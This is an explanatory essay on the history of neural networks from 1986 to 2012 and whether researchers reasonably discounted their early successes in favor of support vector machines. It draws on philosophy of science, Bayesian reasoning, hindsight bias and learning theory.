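# Was it reasonable to discount early neural network successes in the 1990s and 2000s?

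## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012: what was achieved and what was discounted

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple units. Numbers pass from layer to layer along connections, and the strengths of those connections, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Most of the systems now sold as artificial intelligence (AI) are neural networks. The idea goes back to the 1940s, and by 1986 researchers had worked out the main procedure for training networks with several layers. But between about 1995 and 2010, the common view in machine learning, the field that studies how programs can learn from data, was that other methods were more promising. Researchers knew that networks read cheques for banks and held records for recognizing handwritten digits, but they discounted these successes, which had little influence on what they believed or which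 projects they chose.

In 2012 a neural network won the main competition in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years networks had displaced other methods in vision, speech recognition and translation. In hindsight, discounting the early successes looks like a mistake. Whether it was a mistake given the evidence available in, say, 2000 depends first on how the competing methods work, what the early networks had done, and how many researchers actually held a low opinion of them.

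### How a neural network learns

Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that flattens very large and very small values. A network for recognizing digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and puts out ten numbers, one for each digit. One or more layers of "hidden" units sit between the input and the output. The weights start at random, so the first answers are useless, and training changes the weights until the answers improve.

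The difficulty is to know which weights to change. A weight in the last layer acts directly on the answer, but a weight further back acts through every unit that comes after it. Backpropagation handles this with the chain rule of calculus:

1. Run an example through the network and store the output of every unit.
2. Compare the final outputs with the correct ones to get an error E, for instance half the sum of the squared differences.
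3. For each output unit j, compute δⱼ, the rate at which E changes as the sum arriving at that unit changes.
4. Work backwards. For a unit i in the layer below, δᵢ = f′(aᵢ) · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ, where aᵢ is the sum arriving at unit i, f′ is the slope of its curve, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j.
5. Change each weight by a small step against its gradient. The gradient for wⱼᵢ is δⱼ times the output of unit i.

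One backward pass computes the gradient for every weight in the network, with about as much computation as running the example forward. The training program repeats the cycle over thousands of examples.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* by showing that hidden units come to represent important features of the task that nobody has specified. The perceptron, a network from the late 1950s, could not learn such features because it had only one layer of adjustable weights.

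### What a convolutional network adds

An ordinary neural network has no built-in information about the layout of an image. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt pointed out in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that if the pixels of every picture are shuffled in the same way and the network is retrained, the results will be identical. A convolutional network is designed to use that layout. It slides small filters, learned by backpropagation, across the whole image and records how strongly each spot matches, on the reasoning that a stroke or corner worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere.

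In 1989, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories presented a zip code reader that shows how much sharing weights reduces the number a network must learn. The network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. Its first layer had four filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter fed a grid of 576 units, which all shared the same 26 weights (25 for the pixels and one constant). The next layer averaged the results over blocks of four units, so that a slightly displaced stroke made less difference. Twelve further grids combined these simple features into more complex ones. After another averaging layer, ten output units gave the answer.

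The team trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office, along with 2,549 printed ones. Training took about three days on a workstation of the time. The network misclassified 3.4% of new digits. To bring errors on the handwritten digits down to 1%, it had to reject 9% of them as unreadable. The 9% figure is somewhat optimistic because Le Cun and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the test set, as they acknowledged. The task was also narrower than reading an envelope, since Postal Service contractors had already located each zip code and cut it into single digits. Faulty cutting caused about half of the remaining errors. Still, the handwritten digits came from real mail, and the input was little more than raw pixels. In the team's previous system, people had chosen the first layers of weights by hand.

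### How a support vector machine differs

The method that overtook neural networks in researchers' esteem was the support vector machine (SVM). It is the best-known kernel method, that is, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. To classify a new item x, an SVM compares it with stored training examples and takes a weighted vote:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training example xᵢ, K is the similarity measure, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Training finds the constant b and the weights αᵢ that give the boundary between the classes the widest possible margin on either side. Most of the αᵢ are usually zero, and the examples with nonzero weights are called support vectors.

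Choosing K for an SVM amounts to choosing a very large set of features in advance. Training then learns a single layer of weights on top of them. Finding those weights is a convex problem, which means that every local minimum is a global one, so two laboratories with the same data and settings will get the same answer. Neural network training has no such guarantee. But an SVM cannot adapt its features to the task, as Rumelhart and colleagues had said networks could. If the raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, a person has to design a better one.

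The two methods came out of the same laboratory. According to Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, SVMs were invented in 1991 in a Bell Labs group that included Vladimir Vapnik, who devised the algorithm, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known advocates of neural networks. Bernhard Boser, who first programmed Vapnik's algorithm there, was also the second author of the zip code paper. The people who developed the rival to neural networks therefore knew firsthand what networks could do.

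### From the first successes to ImageNet

The 1986 paper set off a wave of enthusiasm, and over the next decade networks did well on a handful of very different tasks:

- Bell Labs' convolutional networks read the digits of zip codes and later the amounts on bank cheques.
- NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the mid-1980s, learned to convert written English into speech sounds, so that a synthesizer could read a text aloud.
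- ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's system at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a van along roads from camera images in the late 1980s.
- TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro at IBM presented in 1992, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players.
- Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others put networks inside speech recognizers around 1990, where the network estimated which speech sound each short slice of a recording contained and a statistical model assembled the sounds into words.

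Of these, only the digit and cheque readers were clearly deep networks, with several layers of learned features between input and output. The others typically had one hidden layer, so they were evidence that backpropagation worked but much weaker evidence that adding more layers would help.

The cheque reader had the most commercial success. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the manufacturer NCR built the Bell Labs technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, after successful field trials. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, 1997) reported that the system read millions of cheques a month, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) put the figure at several million a day. According to a history by the journalist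 Cade Metz, the system at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

By then, researchers were moving to other methods, including SVMs and graphical models, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them. The leading type of graphical model was the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl had set out in a 1988 book. Haigh describes a broad turn in AI toward probability, which at first owed little to neural networks. Meanwhile, LeCun and others got poor results when they tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee recounts in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

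A few groups kept working on neural networks: Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Much of their effort went into unsupervised learning, in which a network looks for structure in unlabelled data. In Communications of the ACM in 2017, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik judged that this work had brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. But *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) lists other kinds of results, such as contests that networks won in 1994, in 2003 and again from 2009, and a 2010 record on handwritten digits set by plain backpropagation on graphics processors.

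The turning point came with ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton and then Stanford released in 2009. From 2010 Li's team ran a yearly competition using 1.4 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. Its five best guesses included the right category for 85% of the images, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. Lee notes that its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. But it was much larger, with 60 million weights compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network.

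Even this result did not convince everyone at once. Malik, who was there when the team presented it, remembers a debate about whether the success would carry over to other tasks, such as finding objects within a scene, and whether other groups could repeat it. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to check, and the answer was clear within a year or two.

### How far the consensus reached

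Most accounts of the consensus were written after 2012, once it had failed, and hindsight may have exaggerated them, so a paper from 2003 is especially useful. Simard and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, began it by observing that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor in research in the last 5 years". They also reported that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the main machine learning conferences, had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods (a family of techniques for approximate probability calculations) in the title were more likely to be. This correlation could reflect the reviewers' taste or the quality of the submissions, but it does show which way the field was moving.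 Simard's coauthor John Platt had devised one of the standard algorithms for training SVMs, so the paper was not merely a complaint from researchers whose own method had lost favor.

Later recollections are consistent with this. Malik remembers the point about titles as an inside joke. He also writes that before 2012 mainstream computer vision researchers did not believe networks could compete with hand-designed features, and regarded MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, as a "toy" dataset. Malik counts himself among the sceptics, so his account is better evidence than the same claim from someone who had been proved right. Lee took the introductory AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Li, whose dataset made the 2012 result possible, had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

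Textbooks give a more mixed impression. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge (2022) reviewed how several of them treated neural networks. Matthew Ginsberg's 1993 textbook explained simple networks clearly but gave no algorithm for training them, and Ginsberg doubted that the approach could scale. Two years later Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard text. They gave networks one of its 27 chapters, covering backpropagation and the mathematics behind it. They also listed many problems and concluded that networks in their present form were not a suitable basis for AI. They were far from dismissing networks, though, since they thought students should learn the method.

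Haigh, who was a computer science student at Manchester in the early 1990s, recalls that neural networks then looked new and exciting. The image processing specialist Roy Davies told Computer Vision News (2018) that their demise came toward the end of the decade, after which work on them continued as "a sort of underground movement". Together with the 2003 paper, these recollections suggest that the consensus was still forming in 1995 and was firm only by about 2000. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes an older hostility from researchers who built AI from logic and explicit rules and had long mocked neural networks. The researchers who turned to SVMs, by contrast, accepted learning from data but thought they had found a better way to do it.

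The consensus against neural networks was weaker outside machine learning research. Banks kept using networks to read cheques, card companies used them to detect fraud, and psychologists kept them as models of the mind. Specialists in document analysis also had good reason to stay with them. Simard and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, the best result up to that time, and cited other groups whose networks had also achieved state-of-the-art results on documents.

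Researchers still dispute how complete the neglect was. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream vision and machine learning researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 competition. Schmidhuber called this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. He pointed to a 2011 traffic sign contest in which his group's convolutional networks made half as many errors as people did and a third as many as the nearest rival program, which LeCun co-authored. Both sides are partly right. The contest was highly visible, but it took place at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, whose audience needed little persuading that neural networks worked. Malik recalls telling Hinton that computer vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. Neural networks had no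 comparable success on those datasets until 2012.

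## What it means for the discounting to have been reasonable

When Malik and other vision researchers wanted to see results on their own datasets, they were judging how likely neural networks were to succeed. Such a judgment affects what people work on but doesn't determine it. A researcher in 2000 could have thought that networks would probably never become the dominant method, chosen SVMs for a doctoral thesis, and still hoped that a few laboratories would keep working on networks. Asking whether the discounting was reasonable therefore means asking how likely networks were to succeed given the evidence, whether an individual should have worked on them, and how the field should have divided its effort.

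### Believing in a method and working on it

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. The same distinction applies to methods. Larry Laudan was one of the first philosophers to draw attention to the distinction, according to *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on what makes ideas worth pursuing. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its ability to solve problems is improving faster than that of its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) describes and criticizes this test in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. A young approach can pass the test while it still solves fewer problems than an old one. By this test, it made sense to take up neural networks in the late 1980s, and to leave them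 for SVMs ten years later if SVMs were then improving faster.

The test works less well for a whole field. If every researcher applies it to the same record, they all move to the same approach at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated this problem with an imaginary example from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on a day in 1787, the evidence favors the old phlogiston theory of burning over its rival by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon an experiment by Lavoisier reverses those numbers, and as soon as the news spreads, every rational chemist switches to the rival theory. Each chemist has followed the evidence, but because it was so evenly balanced, the community would have done better to keep people working on both theories.

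Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence made du Toit's own choice irrational.

Kitcher thinks a scientist who only wants to arrive at true beliefs has every reason to work on the theory that is most likely to be true. Working on a less likely theory is rational only for someone who takes account of what other scientists are doing, either for the community's sake or because there is more credit to be won where fewer people are looking. So he thinks it is not enough to say that everyone should believe the better-supported theory while some people work on the other one.

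### How far a success should raise the probability

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an early success could reasonably have changed someone's mind. Suppose a researcher starts with a 5% probability that neural networks will become the dominant method, and a network then succeeds at some practical task. The researcher thinks such a success had an 80% probability if networks are going to become dominant and a 30% probability if they are not, since plenty of methods do well on one task and go no further.

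Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The success multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, which makes them 2.67 to 19, a probability of about 12%. Three independent successes multiply the original odds by 2.67³, or about 19, which makes them about even, a probability of about 50%.

| What the researcher learns | Probability that networks become dominant |
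|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One success | 12% |
| Two independent successes | 27% |
| Three independent successes | 50% |
| Three successes, the last two largely predictable from the first | 15% |
| One success and one independent failure | 4% |
| Three independent successes and one independent failure | 22% |

The 15% figure assumes that after the first success, each later one had a probability of 0.9 if networks were going to become dominant and 0.8 if they were not. The later successes then add little evidence, because the researcher expected them either way. This roughly describes Bell Labs' zip code and cheque readers, which came from the same laboratory and did similar work. NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon were more independent of them and of each other, though their networks were typically shallower.

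With these numbers, a failure has a probability of 0.2 if networks are going to become dominant and 0.7 if they are not, so a single failure outweighs a single success. Someone who counted the cheque readers but not the poor results on larger images would have been far too confident in networks.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. A researcher who thought that methods with no wider future still succeed at tasks like these 60% of the time would move only from 5% to about 7%. Two people could therefore agree on everything networks had done by 2000 and still disagree about what it meant, because they had different views on how often methods with no wider future produce good demonstrations.

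### How a field should divide its effort

A researcher who arrives at 12% should still expect networks to fall short. Whether anyone should pay for work on them is a separate matter, and Kitcher's paper includes a model that helps to answer it. Suppose N researchers are trying to solve a problem, n of them use method 1, and the rest use method 2. The chance that method i succeeds with n people working on it is

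pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The chance that one of them does is then highest when

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and it pays to divide the researchers whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that networks have the 12% chance from the example, the leading rival has an 84% chance, and there is a 4% chance that neither works. There are 100 researchers, and k is 0.05, which means 20 people can realize about 63% of a method's potential. If all 100 work on the rival, the chance of success is 83%. The best division puts 69 on the rival and 31 on networks, which raises the chance to 91%. Moving just ten people to networks captures more than half of that gain, because the last ten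 people on the rival add very little. So even if all 100 researchers agree that networks will probably fail, it is a mistake for all of them to work on something else.

The conclusion depends on k. If k is 0.01 instead, 20 people realize only 18% of a method's potential, and the formula assigns everyone to the rival. It makes sense to assign workers to a long shot only if a modest number of them can make real progress. Kitcher's parallel argument for rival theories also gives less support to long shots, because it assumes the two theories are almost equally probable.

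Kitcher also asks whether ambition might spread researchers out without anyone planning it. Suppose each researcher wants a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When the two methods have similar prospects and added effort quickly raises their chances of success, people divide themselves roughly in proportion to those prospects, which can come close to the best division. In the example above, however, a researcher who stays with the more popular method has a 0.83% chance of the prize, and one who switches to networks alone has a 0.59% chance. So nobody switches, although the field would gain if 31 people did.

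It is even harder for a researcher to switch to a method alone if the method needs a critical mass of workers before it makes progress. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can bring a whole group along. The groups that Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber led fit this description fairly well.

When a field abandons a method, it also stops producing the evidence that could show the decision was wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this effect in computer simulations where each scientist uses whichever method currently looks best and learns from colleagues' results. If the better method gives poor results early on by chance and everyone hears about them, they all drop it, and no new results arrive to correct the mistake. Zollman concluded that a community can sometimes do better when its members communicate less, because some of them keep using the unpopular method longer.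 *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2017) showed that this benefit depends on the model's settings, so it would be unwise to recommend less communication to any real field. The need for some temporary variety is better supported. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements, including stubborn individuals and sparse contacts, help groups by preserving different solutions while the group moves toward agreement.

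Zollman's historical example has not held up well. For decades doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium was the major cause. According to the usual account, researchers had given up on bacteria because of a single 1954 study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found none, using a method that could not detect the kind that causes ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by 1954. They add that other examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. The ulcer case therefore gives little support to the idea that machine learning researchers gave up on networks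 because a few discouraging results spread too widely.

### Three verdicts on the sceptics

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, the writer Gwern Branwen asked of those who had ignored neural networks, "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" Branwen has also asked whether the sceptics were wrong for the right reasons, like the ancient Greeks who had excellent grounds for rejecting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. There are three main answers.

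One view is that the consensus was right on the evidence but unlucky. On this view, researchers in 2000 compared methods using the data and computers they had, and other methods looked better than neural networks. Supporters of networks could say that more computing power would change the results, but they could not prove it. Branwen comes close to this position, describing an "epistemic trap" in which the most general methods look worst while computers are weak, and so lose the funding they would need to look better. Branwen argues that the trap was unavoidable, and that inventing backpropagation or convolutional networks decades earlier would have made little difference. Branwen defends the sceptics in this way despite disagreeing with them about networks, having written in *2019 News* that "scaling is working" and that the evidence increasingly favored building AI from very large networks.

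Another answer is that the field ignored evidence it should have taken seriously. Networks trained by essentially the same procedure had succeeded at tasks as different as reading cheques and playing backgammon. People who take this view think that such a range of successes called for an explanation, and that calling MNIST a toy dataset was a way of avoiding one. They can also point to Schmidhuber's list of contest victories. But they need to answer another of Branwen's questions: "what graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?" Branwen could not remember any graphs of neural network performance from the period. To show that the sceptics missed something, one has to find results that a sceptic could have seen at the time and that would have been surprising if networks had no wider future, not just results that look impressive now.

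The third answer is that the sceptics' beliefs were defensible but the field's near-total withdrawal of effort was not. Someone who holds this view can accept a figure like 12% and still argue that it was a good reason to keep a substantial minority working on networks. The criticism then falls mainly on funders, reviewers and hiring committees, since each researcher who left may have chosen sensibly. This view has two weaknesses. Some groups did survive, so the critic has to say how many more researchers there should have been. And if Branwen is right that networks only needed cheaper computers, more researchers would have achieved little, which in Kitcher's model means that k was small.

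### How knowing the outcome distorts the judgment

Anyone choosing between these answers today knows that networks won, and so may be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments on this bias. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events and outcomes, hearing that something had happened raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

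Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average rise in the probability they gave it was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it, the rise was 8.7 points. Judging now what researchers should have thought in 2000 is close to that second task.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks. Similarly, the neural networks that read cheques probably stand out more in the history of the 1990s now than they did then. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more people multiplied its odds after learning of it, which is a particular worry when an unfashionable method wins.

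The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures from 2024 and 2025.

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a man with a heart condition whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

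This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a large effect, even among participants who said outcomes should not count. The bias can also make a decision look better than it was. If networks had failed in 2012, Hinton's decades of work on them might now look like stubbornness, although the evidence he had in 2000 would have been the same.

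Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can still be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If we knew only that researchers gave up on neural networks in the 1990s and that networks later succeeded, we could reasonably suspect that the researchers had overlooked something. But their papers, test results and textbooks survive, and the more completely these show what the researchers knew, the less the result in 2012 can add to the evidence about their decision.

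## Learning theory and convexity as reasons to prefer kernel methods

By the late 1990s, researchers had two theoretical arguments for preferring SVMs to neural networks. First, SVM training always finds the best solution to its optimization problem. Second, theorems seemed to explain why an SVM should do well on new data. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, explained both arguments to newcomers and acknowledged the gaps in the second.

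### Why SVM training has one answer

Training an SVM to separate two classes works as follows:

1. The kernel gives every training example a list of features, z. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, one common kernel corresponds to 183,181,376 features, each a product of four pixel values. The program never writes them out, because it can get the same result by comparing the pixels of two images directly.
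2. A boundary between the classes is the set of points where w·z + b = 0, with one weight in w for each feature. If the nearest examples on either side give values of +1 and −1, the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector.
3. The widest gap therefore comes from the smallest ‖w‖² that puts every example i on the correct side, which means yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1.
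4. If no boundary separates the classes completely, example i may fall short by an amount ξᵢ. Training then minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, where the researcher chooses C, the price of falling short.

The cost function in step 4 is bowl-shaped, or convex. Every setting of the weights on the straight line between two allowed settings is also allowed, and the cost along that line never rises above a straight line joining the costs at its ends. So if a better setting exists anywhere, moving slightly toward it lowers the cost, and the program can't get stuck at a worse one.

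Step 4 involves a compromise, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995) introduced in *Support-Vector Networks*. They point out that finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. To make the problem convex, they added up the shortfalls instead of counting the errors.

The result is still only the best boundary for the kernel that the researcher picked. Burges called the kernel "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters" and considered its choice an open research problem. The best weights on poor features can still do worse than imperfect weights on good ones. Convexity spared researchers from having to restart training from different random weights, but it did not guarantee an accurate result.

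### Local minima, hardness and vanishing gradients

Neural network training is not convex. Swapping two hidden units in a trained network, along with all their weights, leaves its outputs unchanged, and so its error too. But halfway between the original and swapped weights, the two units have identical weights and act as a single unit, so the error is usually higher. The error surface therefore has many separate valleys. Valleys that are copies of each other are equally good, but researchers worried that some valleys were much shallower than others and that training would end in one of those.

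Training error gives some indication of how often training ends in poor local minima, which their existence alone does not show. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), describes a Bell Labs zip code reader with 9,760 weights, separate from the one with 2,578. The network misclassified only 10 of its 7,291 training digits but 102 of 2,007 test digits, so whatever minimum it had reached, its performance was not limited by a failure to fit the training data.

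A second worry came from complexity theory. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, which is about the smallest that has a hidden layer. Each unit switches on when its weighted sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify a given set of examples perfectly. They started from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether a set of objects can be divided in two so that no group on a given list lies entirely on one side. They turned each object into a negative example and each group into a positive one, so that the two hidden units' boundaries mark out the two halves of the division. Any fast method for training the network would therefore also solve the division problem quickly.

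Blum and Rivest's hardness result concerns the worst case for a network of fixed size that has to fit every example. They noted that a different network, or a different way of presenting the inputs, might make the same examples easy to learn. For a related network, they showed that adding the products of all pairs of inputs was enough to make training fast. A simple polynomial kernel supplies those same products, so the paper can be read as an argument for kernels, but equally as an argument for larger networks. This kind of hardness also did not cleanly separate kernel methods from neural networks, since Cortes and Vapnik had met it too and avoided it by changing the objective.

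Abrahamsen and colleagues later showed, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that the general training problem is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers, which most experts think is harder than the NP-complete problems. By then people were training very large networks every day. The worst-case theorems were correct but had little bearing on the cases that came up in practice.

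Vanishing gradients were a more practical problem. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the connecting weights and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The standard S-shaped function, which runs from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4. If the weights are around 1 and each unit has one main connection, ten layers shrink the signal to at most (1/4)¹⁰, about one millionth of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. Large weights can instead make the signal grow out of control. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published their own analysis in 1994. Both analyses mainly concerned recurrent networks, which process sequences by feeding their outputs back in, so that every time step acts as another layer.

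These analyses identified a real obstacle to deep networks, and a researcher in 2000 was right to take it seriously. But they traced the obstacle to particular activation functions and weights, which people could change. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already published a recurrent network designed to avoid it in 1997. The general belief that networks with many layers were too difficult to train went well beyond what anyone had proved. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how vanishing gradients and local minima gave rise to that belief.

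### What the standard bound implied for a real network

The other argument for SVMs concerned generalization, or how well a model does on data it has not seen. A model flexible enough to fit any training data might memorize it. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced a measure of this flexibility, now called the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that a model can label in every possible way, using two labels, by adjusting its weights. A straight line in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it cannot do this for any four points, so its VC dimension is three. A flat boundary in n dimensions has a VC dimension of n + 1.

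A generalization bound then limits the error on new data. In the version that Burges gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

test error ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l )

where h is the VC dimension and l is the number of training examples. The bound holds whatever the data are like, as long as the training and test examples come independently from the same source.

To apply the formula to the network with 9,760 weights, h = 9,760 is a fair rough choice, because the bounds then available on the VC dimension of neural networks grew at least in proportion to the number of weights. The two numbers aren't always close, and Burges describes a model with a single adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension. With l = 7,291 and η = 0.05, the expression in square brackets is about 13,683. Dividing by 7,291 gives 1.88, whose square root is 1.37.

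So the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 137%, which is true of any classifier because no error rate can exceed 100%. The measured error was 5%. (Strictly, the bound applies to two-class problems, such as telling 3s from all other digits, but the conclusion is the same.) It would take about 26,000 training digits to bring the bound below 100%, and about 39 million to guarantee a test error within five percentage points of the training error.

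*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) derived a more specific result for networks of threshold units. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about W/ε examples are enough for a network with W weights to reach an error rate of ε. For 10% error, that is ten examples per weight. It also proved a partial converse, that with many fewer examples any learning method will often fail on some kinds of data, though these need not include handwritten digits.

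In 1987, Bernard Widrow, who had built early neural networks around 1960, also recommended ten examples per weight as a rule of thumb. By this rule, the network with 9,760 weights needed 97,600 digits, over 13 times as many as it had.

In 1989 Morgan and Bourlard tested such rules in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*. They trained networks of different sizes to identify speech sounds in slices of recorded German, using 26,767 training examples from a single speaker. The best network had nearly one weight per example, about nine times as many as Widrow's rule allows, and got 62.7% of new slices right. A network with ten times as many weights as that still got 59.6% right. Their best conventional statistical classifier got 53.0% right, though it was given only one slice at a time while the networks were given nine.

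Training ended when these networks' results on separate data stopped improving. In another experiment, with artificial data, Morgan and Bourlard kept training past that point. Between 5,000 and 10,000 rounds of training, their largest network's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.1% on new data but rose from 47% to 91% on the training data. They concluded that the existing guidelines might be too cautious if training stopped early, but that networks with far more weights than examples would still do worse than smaller ones. This evidence suggests that overfitting was a real but manageable danger.

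Neural network designers also worried about having too many free parameters. Le Cun and colleagues described minimizing that number as their basic design principle, and they did this by sharing weights across the image. Convolutional networks came partly from the same theory that their critics cited against large networks.

### Whether the guarantees really favored SVMs

SVMs look much worse by the same count of weights. Cortes and Vapnik trained them on about 7,300 postal digits, using kernels that corresponded to between 256 and about 10¹⁶ features. The table compares one of these SVMs with the two zip code networks, using Burges's exact count of the SVM's features. The error rates come from slightly different tests.

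| Classifier | Weights | Training digits | Shortfall under Widrow's rule | VC term in the bound | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with heavy weight sharing | 2,578 | 9,840 | 2.6 times | 0.89 | 3.4% |
| Larger network | 9,760 | 7,291 | 13 times | 1.37 | 5.0% |
| SVM with fourth-degree kernel | 183 million | 7,300 | 250,000 times | no usable value | 4.3% |

Supporters of SVMs answered that the width of the margin matters, not the number of features. The formal result applies to a close relative of the SVM that makes no prediction for points inside the margin or outside the region where the training data lie. If that region has diameter D and the margin is at least M wide, the VC dimension is at most about D²/M² + 1, however many features there are. If D is ten times M, the bound is 101. Cortes and Vapnik's results fit this. As they went from second-degree to seventh-degree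 kernels, the number of features grew from about 33,000 to 10¹⁶, while the test error stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%.

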